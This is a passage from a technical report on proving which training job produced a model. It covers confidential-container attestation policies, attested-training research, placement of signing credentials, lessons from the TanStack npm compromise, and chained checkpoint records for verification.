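Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs each pod in its own small VM. The Confidential Containers project combines it with TDX or SEV-SNP. The VM boots from a generic image, and an agent inside it then starts the containers specified by software on the host. The launch measurement is therefore the same for Job A, Job B and an unrelated web server.

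To identify the pod, the operator supplies a policy that lists what the agent may do. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* explains that the `genpolicy` tool can produce this policy from a pod's definition. The operator puts the policy in a configuration document, the init-data, and the host places a hash of that document in the hardware report. A talk at FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference, explained that the policy is supplied this way because it is specific to each workload, while the VM image is generic.

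Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes the process in Contrast. For Job A, it would go like this:

1. On a computer that the lab trusts, Contrast's command-line program reads the Job and writes a policy containing the image digest and the permitted arguments and environment variables.
2. It attaches the init-data to the pod template as an annotation, so all 64 workers and any replacements carry the same document.
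3. When a worker starts, the host puts the document's hash in the report's launch field, called `HOSTDATA` on AMD processors and `MRCONFIGID` on Intel ones.
4. A program inside the VM hashes the document it received and stops the VM's startup if the two hashes differ.
5. The agent then refuses any request from the host that the policy doesn't allow.
6. The worker sends its hardware report to Contrast's Coordinator, which also runs in a confidential VM. The Coordinator issues a certificate if the hash is on the lab's approved list.

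If Job B's author attached Job A's policy to Job B's pods, the hash would be correct, but the agent would refuse to start a container with `/data/other`. If the author instead attached a policy that allows `/data/other`, the container would start, but the policy's hash wouldn't be on the list, so the Coordinator would refuse the certificate. The same would happen if a cluster administrator tried either approach. This is a major advantage over designs that use webhooks or a token service, which a cluster administrator can change.

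The policy hash covers less than a digest of the whole Job. Contrast builds it from the pod template, so a version of Job A with eight workers instead of 64 would probably have the same hash. The host can also leave out containers or environment variables that the policy lists. If the training code read its dataset path from an environment variable and defaulted to `/data/other`, the host could switch datasets by omitting the variable. Passing the path as a required command-line argument is safer, because Contrast guarantees the full command line.

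Contrast can generate policies for a plain Job but ignores custom objects, which would include Kubeflow's TrainJob and JobSet. A lab that uses Kubeflow would have to extract the resulting Jobs or pods and generate policies from those. The policy also must not contain secrets, because it is stored in an annotation, which is visible to anyone who can read the pod's definition.

#### Policies that are too loose

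An operator can use all of these mechanisms and still fail to distinguish the two jobs. One sample policy in *Init-Data* restricts the image digest and blocks extra commands, but doesn't check the container's arguments. Job A and Job B could both run under that policy, and their reports would contain the same hash. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns that its product's default agent policy is permissive and unsuitable for production. Red Hat tells operators to at least stop administrators from running commands inside the pod.

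Confidential Containers releases secrets through a system called Trustee, which can hold a signing key and give it only to a VM with acceptable evidence. According to NVIDIA, Trustee by default denies requests from clients that haven't presented valid hardware evidence. Job B's VM could also present valid evidence, because it is a real confidential VM. To reserve the key for Job A, the operator has to add a rule that checks the init-data hash, which Confidential Containers supports.

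The choice of secret matters as well. A lab might encrypt the approved dataset and release its decryption key only to Job A. This protects the data from Job B, but Job B can still train on something else. Withholding the signing key stops Job B from passing off the result as Job A's.

### Research on attested training

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies hardware attestation to model training and records the data as well as the software. The Intel Labs prototype works with Kubeflow and runs the training code in a TDX virtual machine. A helper container hashes every input and output of each stage, including datasets and checkpoints. It then uses a key generated in the protected environment to sign a record linking those hashes to the hardware evidence.

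Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. A verifier can therefore trace a finished model back through training to the prepared dataset. The prototype stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, which checks their signatures and measurements before accepting them.

If somebody replaced the files under `/data/approved`, the dataset hash in Atlas's record would change, but a digest of the job specification would not. The verifier would still need to know the right hash. Some of the record comes from Kubeflow's metadata service and is only as reliable as the Kubeflow installation, unless that service also runs in a protected VM.

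Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker tests used base models of about two billion parameters on Intel Xeon processors. The prototype added less than 8% to training time in every test, and for BERT most of the extra time was spent producing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

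The Atlas paper describes these measurements as preliminary. An 8% overhead would lengthen a 30-day run by up to 2.4 days, but measurements from fine-tuning small models are a weak guide to the overhead of pretraining a large one on 64 machines. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Chrapek and colleagues fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's protected environments with less than 10% overhead. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that Atlas could be extended with Laminator, a system that uses hardware attestation to back up statements about a model's properties.

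### GPUs and runs on many machines

Large training runs do most of their computation on GPUs, so protecting only the CPU leaves much of it unprotected. The Atlas prototype protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but its developers describe attesting the GPU itself as a challenge. Commercial support has since improved. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, Confidential Space has supported NVIDIA's H100 for general use since April 2026. Each VM can have only one GPU.

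The Confidential Space token reports the GPU's model, its driver and firmware versions, and whether its confidential mode is on. A policy has to check the mode explicitly, because a development setting called `DEVTOOLS` looks much like the normal mode to software but turns off the security protections. Google notes that the mode claim covers only the GPU's driver, not the whole device.

Kubernetes users have more choice. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce the first general release of a design that combines its confidential GPUs with Kata Containers. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists these configurations, among others:

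| Hardware | GPUs in one confidential VM |
|---|---|
| HGX H100 and H200 servers | One, or several in a special mode called Protected PCIe |
| HGX B200 and B300 servers | One or several |
| RTX Pro 6000 | One |

NVIDIA requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same VM. On servers with eight GPUs, Job A could not run as 64 pods with one GPU each. The lab would have to rewrite it as eight pods with eight GPUs each, which would change the specification and its digest.

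Google also offers confidential nodes with H100s on its Kubernetes service, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. These protect the node as a whole from the host. A lab that wanted evidence about one pod's arguments would still need a mechanism to measure or enforce them.

Each of these configurations describes a single VM, but a run on several servers needs several VMs, and each produces its own report. A valid report from the worker that saves the model therefore doesn't show what the other workers ran or whether they sent harmful updates.

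The workers therefore need to check one another before they exchange updates. With Contrast, they could require a certificate from the Coordinator on every connection, since only pods with an approved policy can get one. With Confidential Space, a worker could ask each peer for an attestation token whose nonce comes from the encrypted connection between them. Google Cloud recommends this method because it stops a man-in-the-middle attacker from relaying another workload's token. Either way, the training traffic has to use the protected connections, and the overhead could be much higher for a tightly coupled run than for a single VM. Spoczynski and colleagues leave coordination between training nodes to future work.

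### Data after launch, and the remaining trust

Like a specification digest, launch evidence doesn't cover files or code that the job fetches later. Contrast doesn't check the integrity of mounted volumes, and Google Cloud warns that whoever supplies an encrypted dataset can poison it. A malformed file could also exploit a bug in the approved program and take control of it.

A dataset manifest, passed by digest in the arguments, works better here than on an ordinary node. A node administrator can't easily remove the code that checks files against it, because the hardware evidence identifies the image and the processor protects the running program's memory. Someone must still review the code to confirm that it checks every file and loads nothing else.

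A verifier who relies on this evidence has to trust Intel or AMD to protect the keys behind the reports, and NVIDIA if the job uses its GPUs. They also have to track security updates, since a flaw in old firmware might let an attacker forge a report or read a VM's memory. Google's token includes a claim about the status of its TDX firmware, but the claim shows only that the firmware was current when Google began to roll it out, so Google's machines may not meet Intel's latest requirements.

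The attestation service must also be trusted, because it could issue a token for a VM that never ran. In Confidential Space, Google runs both this service and the software that provides the virtual TPM. Since May 2026, customers using TDX have been able to use Intel's attestation service instead, so that one company checks the evidence and another runs the machines. With Contrast, a lab can run the Coordinator itself, and an outside verifier can check the Coordinator's hardware report. The expected values for that check come with Contrast's command-line program, so the verifier needs a genuine copy of the program.

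Physical access is a harder problem when a developer trains on its own hardware. Atlas assumes that the hardware works correctly and excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. Those assumptions are easier to accept when a cloud company owns the machines and has no stake in the model. A developer that wanted to pass off Job B's model as Job A's could tamper with the processors in its own building for as long as it liked.

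## Who should hold the signing credential, and what one signature covers

A credential with the correct digest for Job A can still be used to sign a false statement, because the digest doesn't limit what the holder signs. If the token is in the training container, any code running there can sign any file as Job A. The platform should therefore keep the credential out of the job and sign through its own service. Even then, a single signature at the end is poor evidence of what happened in the 30 days before it. For example, the run may have resumed from a checkpoint that another job made. Signed records at every checkpoint, each containing the hash of the previous record, cover much more of the run.

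### Keeping the credential away from the training code

Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend letting as few components as possible reach a credential. By that standard, a training container is a poor place for one because it includes so many libraries.

At Build Level 3, SLSA requires the platform to keep the signing secret where only its own build service can use it, out of reach of the user's steps. The platform must also isolate builds from outside influence. Concurrent builds can't influence each other, and a build can't alter the environment of a later one or plant false entries in a cache that other builds use. Nobody can reach into a running build through a service the platform opens, unless the provenance lists that access as an external parameter.

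In keyless signing, the identity token is the secret to protect. Putting a projected token in Job A's training container therefore breaks the Level 3 rule, even though Kubernetes replaces the token every 48 minutes.

The rule about outside access matters more for training than for software builds, which usually finish within hours. During a 30-day run, an engineer will probably want to open a shell in one of the pods to diagnose a slowdown. To meet Level 3, the platform would have to block such sessions or list them in the provenance. If it listed them, a verifier comparing the provenance with Job A's specification would find an entry that nobody had approved and have to decide whether to accept it.

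### The TanStack compromise

An attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, showed what can happen when a job can reach its own signing identity. A release job on GitHub Actions publishes the libraries to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The job proves its identity with a short-lived OpenID Connect token, much as Job A would with a projected token.

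On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, they got their own code to run inside the release job, took the job's live identity token and used it to publish directly, without stealing any npm tokens. The job's normal publishing step never ran because the tests before it had failed. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that the attackers didn't modify the release workflow.

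The malicious packages also searched the machines that installed them for credentials, including Kubernetes service-account tokens, and tried to spread through other packages the victims maintained. According to SLSA, the total eventually reached more than 170 packages. A training job that installed an affected version at startup could have had its token stolen in the same way.

All 84 versions carried valid provenance that named the expected builder, repository and workflow and was indistinguishable from that of a genuine release. npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and authentic provenance but not isolation. In its analysis of the attack, SLSA disputes several news reports that the packages had met Level 3. The attackers' code entered the release job through a cache that a less trusted job could write to, and then reached the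 signing identity. SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack by isolating the cache.

SLSA argues that the provenance worked as intended because it accurately recorded which platform built the packages, from which repository and through which workflow. It was never meant to guarantee that the code running inside the build was the code the developers meant to run. Level 2 provenance still stops an outsider from passing off a package built elsewhere as one from TanStack's repository.

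This defence is fair, but it doesn't help the user of a signed package. A check for the expected builder would have passed, and SLSA accepts that no policy on the provenance alone could have solved the problem. Job A has the same problem. If it holds a credential with its own digest, attackers who run code in its training container can use that credential to sign Job B's model. Every design that gives the job its own credential has this weakness, however carefully the platform calculated the digest.

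An outside researcher reported the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack attributes this partly to luck, because the malware broke the tests and made the attack easy to notice. Both release runs failed even though packages had appeared on npm during them, and SLSA suggests an alert for that combination. A training platform's signer could similarly check the Job's status and refuse to sign a "final" model before the run ends. Without that check, someone who stole Job A's token on day 3 could sign a "final" model that day, and the certificate wouldn't show that the run had 27 days left.

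### Three places for the signer

#### Inside the training process

Sigstore proposes building signing into machine-learning frameworks, so that a researcher calls `model.save()` as usual and the framework signs the model. This is the easiest arrangement for researchers. The framework can also hash the weights while they are still in memory, so nobody has time to replace the file before it is signed.

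The training process has the most information about the run and can record which batches of data it read, how many steps it completed and which updates it received from other workers. But a verifier has no evidence for any of this beyond the process's own report. Malicious code in the same container can use the token, change the weights before the process hashes them, or report data that the job never read.

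TanStack's post-mortem lists a related problem with its release job: "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token". Similarly, any code path in a training container with a mounted token can sign a model.

#### In a sidecar container

Kubernetes mounts volumes separately for each container, so the pod template can give the signing token only to a sidecar, not to the training program beside it. Service meshes already keep an application's certificate in a separate proxy, as Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho describe.

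The sidecar should read the model from a shared volume, hash it and write the statement itself. If it instead signs any digest the training program sends, the token is safer from theft, but malicious training code can still get any file signed.

The user writes the pod template and could mount the token in the training container, so this arrangement requires admission control to add the sidecar and reject any other mount of the token. The operator should also leave off the option that lets containers in a pod see each other's processes, because it can expose the sidecar's files.

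The automatic token for the API server can also be a risk, because both containers share a service account. If that account has permission to request tokens, the training code could use the automatic token to request another one for signing. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains how to turn off the automatic token with `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. The sidecar's projected token still works because it is in a separate volume.

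A sidecar on an ordinary node would probably fall short of Build Level 3, because it shares a kernel with the training container. SLSA's example of a Level 3 failure is a build that breaks out of its container and reaches the signing material. Putting the pod in a Kata virtual machine (VM) wouldn't separate the two containers either, since both would run inside the same VM.

#### In the control plane

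The training code never handles a control-plane signer's credential. The signer can observe less of the training than the training process can, but the training code can't change what the signer reads from the API server unless the job has permission to do so.

According to Tekton's *Supply Chain Security*, Tekton Chains signs a snapshot of a build's record taken when the build completes. A training signer should instead watch the run from the start and save each change as it happens. By the end of a 30-day run, the cluster may have deleted the records of pods that failed in the first week, and a snapshot of the Job wouldn't show that somebody had changed a pod's image on day 12.

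The table compares the three positions. The SLSA levels are estimates, and they also depend on the rest of the platform.

| | Training process | Sidecar | Control-plane signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Weights in memory, batches, steps and updates from other workers | Files on the shared volume | The stored Job, pod changes, exit status and files in storage |
| What it takes on the job's word | Everything, because the job writes the whole statement | That training produced the files, and which data and steps it used | That training produced the files, and which data and steps it used |
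| Who could misuse the credential | Any code in the container, and the node's administrator | Code that escapes its container, and the node's administrator | The signer's administrators |
| Highest likely SLSA level | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### The hash of the final weights

Even a control-plane signer has to rely on the job for some information, most importantly which file contains the finished model. A training signer could accept a digest from Job A, as Chains does from specially named results in a Tekton task, or it could hash the file in storage.

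SLSA allows the job to supply the digest, even at Level 3, and doesn't classify a false digest as a threat. Its rationale is that a build could always copy an existing file from its input to its output, and would then truthfully have produced that file. If Job B reported the digest of Job A's model, the statement would still name Job B's specification, so a verifier looking for Job A's specification would reject it.

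A false report in the other direction is more serious. If malicious code in Job A reports the digest of Job B's model, the signer will attach Job A's approved specification to that model. SLSA's reasoning still holds in a narrow sense, since Job A could have copied the file, but the verifier wanted to know how the model was trained. The exception for digests is therefore safe only if the code in Job A can be trusted.

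If the signer hashes the file in storage, it can confirm that the file exists and refuse a digest sent from outside the run with a stolen token. But even if only Job A can write to that location, code inside Job A can still download Job B's weights and save them there. Detecting that requires examining how the weights changed during the run.

### How many tokens one run produces

Kubernetes' documentation confirms that the kubelet renews a one-hour token at 80% of its lifetime, which gives these figures for Job A:

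> 0.8 × 60 minutes = 48 minutes between renewals
>
> 30 days = 43,200 minutes
>
> 43,200 ÷ 48 = 900 renewals for each pod
>
> 900 × 64 pods = 57,600 renewals in all

The real number would vary slightly, because pods fail and the kubelet doesn't renew every token at exactly 48 minutes. Each token also stays valid for 12 minutes after its replacement arrives. On average, about 80 valid signing tokens would exist at any moment during the run, and a thief could sign with any one of them.

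Using longer-lived tokens to reduce renewals is a bad trade, because a thief could use a stolen week-long token for up to a week. The kubelet replaces any token after 24 hours, so week-long tokens would still need about 30 renewals per pod, or 1,920 in all.

A job that signs once, at the end, needs only one of the 57,600 tokens. If the operator gives signing tokens to only one worker, the total falls to about 900. It falls to one if a separate pod starts after training, signs the model and exits. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho advise against tokens that outlive their workload, so this pod should request the ten-minute minimum. With a control-plane signer, the training pods hold no signing tokens.

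The certificate covers an even smaller part of the run, ten minutes out of 43,200, or about 0.02%. A job would need 4,320 consecutive certificates to have a valid one throughout, and they would show only that something with a valid token kept requesting them. A longer-lived certificate wouldn't solve this, because its dates limit when the key can sign and don't record what the job did in between.

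### Which pod should sign

If a pod has to sign, it is usually the worker with index 0, which by convention saves the model in many training programs. Giving only that worker the token is difficult in an ordinary Indexed Job, because Kubernetes creates all 64 pods from one template, which lists the token volume. The operator could instead use a JobSet that gives worker 0 its own Job, template and service account.

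A separate pod for signing is better because it doesn't have to run any training code. The platform can supply its image and fix its command. GitHub's route to Build Level 3 is similar. Developers call a shared workflow instead of writing their own signing steps, and SLSA notes that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. The signing pod should also run in its own namespace, away from users who can create pods in `pretrain`, which makes it a small control-plane signer.

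Whichever component signs, one worker's signature doesn't show that the other 63 were uncompromised. SLSA's isolation rules apply to every worker because all 64 pods form one build environment. If an attacker controls worker 41, worker 0 will combine that worker's harmful updates with the rest and save the result, and the signer will produce a valid signature for it.

The platform could ask every worker to report a digest of the final weights. If each worker holds a full copy, all 64 digests should match. If the workers split the model, each can report the digest of its part, and the signer can compare these with the saved files. This would stop a compromised worker 0 from saving a different model at the end. It wouldn't expose worker 41, because every worker would report the same corrupted weights.

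### Restarts and replaced workers

A signed statement should name the run rather than its pods, because few long runs will finish with the pods they started with. Which identifiers survive depends on what failed. This table assumes a JobSet manages the run.

| Event | Pod UID | Job UID | JobSet UID | Specification digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pod fails and the Job controller replaces it | New | Same | Same | Same |
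| The JobSet recreates all its Jobs | New | New | Same | Same |
| Somebody deletes the run and resubmits it | New | New | New | Same |
| Somebody resubmits it with a different learning rate | New | New | New | New |

If the statement lists only the pods that were running at the end, it leaves out every worker that failed earlier, even though they also affected the weights. A compromised worker could send harmful updates for a week and then crash. The signer should keep a list of every pod that took part and when it joined and left. It also needs a rule for the rare case where two pods run for the same index, such as accepting only one final model from each run.

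The specification digest survives the most kinds of restart, but it doesn't identify the checkpoint from which a run resumed. Training programs commonly load the most recent checkpoint in the output directory. Suppose Job B trains on `/data/other` for 29 days and leaves its checkpoint in Job A's output directory. Job A then starts from that checkpoint, trains on the approved data for one day and saves a model. A signer would correctly record that Job A ran to completion under the approved specification and produced that file, even though Job B did nearly all the training.

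A checkpoint in this example resembles the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack, because a trusted job loads something that a less trusted job wrote. SLSA gives two ways to protect a cache. Either only the control plane can write to it, or every entry has its own Level 3 provenance. The first option is awkward for training, because the workers have to write the checkpoints. The platform could let them write to a temporary area and have a trusted service copy each checkpoint into protected storage. Giving every checkpoint its own provenance takes more work, but a verifier can then trace how the model developed.

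### Chained checkpoint records

Suppose that Job A saves a checkpoint every six hours. The control-plane signer writes one record for each, which makes 120 over the run. The twenty-second might look like this:

```json
{
  "sequence": 22,
  "previousRecord": "sha256:0c7d...",
  "jobUid": "9e27b4d1-...",
  "specDigest": "sha256:56ea3eb...",
  "startCheckpoint": "sha256:71be...",
  "endCheckpoint": "sha256:e3a9...",
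  "pods": ["61a8f3c9-...", "..."],
  "observedChanges": ["replaced worker 17"],
  "reportedByJob": {"firstStep": 105001, "lastStep": 110000}
}
```

The signer observes most of these details itself. It hashes the new checkpoint and gets the pods and their changes from the API server. The step numbers come from the training code, so the record keeps them in a separate field. The signer should also confirm that the workers loaded the expected checkpoint after a restart, for example by making only that checkpoint available to them.

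The `previousRecord` field contains the hash of record 21, which contains the hash of record 20, and so on:

> hₙ = H(recordₙ), where recordₙ contains hₙ₋₁

If somebody later edits record 22, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 23, so they would have to rewrite every later record to hide the edit. A single signature on the last record would be enough to protect the contents of all 120 from later edits, but somebody could still invent the whole history on the last day, before signing. The signer should therefore sign each record when it is created and get a timestamp from an outside service.

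A verifier who receives the final model would:

1. check that the model's digest matches the output in the last record;
2. check the signature and timestamp on each record, and that each was signed by the expected signer;
3. follow the hashes back to the first record, checking that each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one;
4. compare every specification digest with the approved list;
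5. check that the first record starts from new random weights or from an approved base model.

In the 29-day example, the chain would either lead back to Job B's specification or stop at a checkpoint with no record, and the verifier would reject the model in both cases. The chain also handles planned changes. If the team lowers the learning rate on day 20 and resubmits the job, later records contain the new digest, and the verifier needs approval for both specifications. A final step that converts the checkpoint to another format needs its own record, since the conversion changes the file's hash.

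Teams sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint because training has become unstable. If the run returns to checkpoint 20 after reaching 22, the chain of records will branch after record 20. The verifier can follow the branch that leads to the final model, but the signer should still keep the abandoned one. Otherwise, a team could hide an unapproved experiment by discarding its records.

#### Cost and remaining gaps

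Signing 120 short records takes little time, but hashing the checkpoints may take a lot. A checkpoint that a run can resume from also contains the optimizer's state, which often takes up more space than the weights. Hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about two and a half minutes at the rate Sigstore reported for signing models, and a little over an hour at the slower rate in *Sentry*. If 64 machines each hashed an equal part, it would take about a minute even at the slower rate. Those machines would have to belong to the signer, because otherwise the signer would again be accepting digests from the workers.

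Keeping every checkpoint would take 120 terabytes. A lab could delete most of them and keep only the records, but nobody could then examine the deleted ones. The lab should use a private log to keep the run's schedule secret.

Ten-minute certificates for all 120 records would be valid for a total of 20 hours, or about 2.8% of the run. The chain covers more of the run than that, because each record fixes the model's state at the start and end of a six-hour segment. But malicious code could still load other weights or read other data within a segment, and the signer would record the resulting checkpoint as usual. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the segments but wouldn't prevent this.

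Someone with the checkpoints, code and data could rerun a segment and compare the result. SLSA recommends a similar check for software, with independent parties rebuilding a package from source on their own machines. Rerunning all of Job A would double the compute used, whereas rerunning one segment would add only 1/120. GPU calculations don't always give identical results, so the comparison would usually have to allow for small differences, and an attacker might be able to hide a change within that allowance.

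The chance of catching a larger change depends on how many segments it affects. If the verifier reruns six segments at random, using 5% of the compute that training took, it has a 5% chance of picking the altered segment if the attacker changed only one, and about a 41% chance of picking at least one if the attacker changed ten. The verifier should choose the segments only after the lab has timestamped the whole chain, so that nobody can prepare just those segments for inspection.
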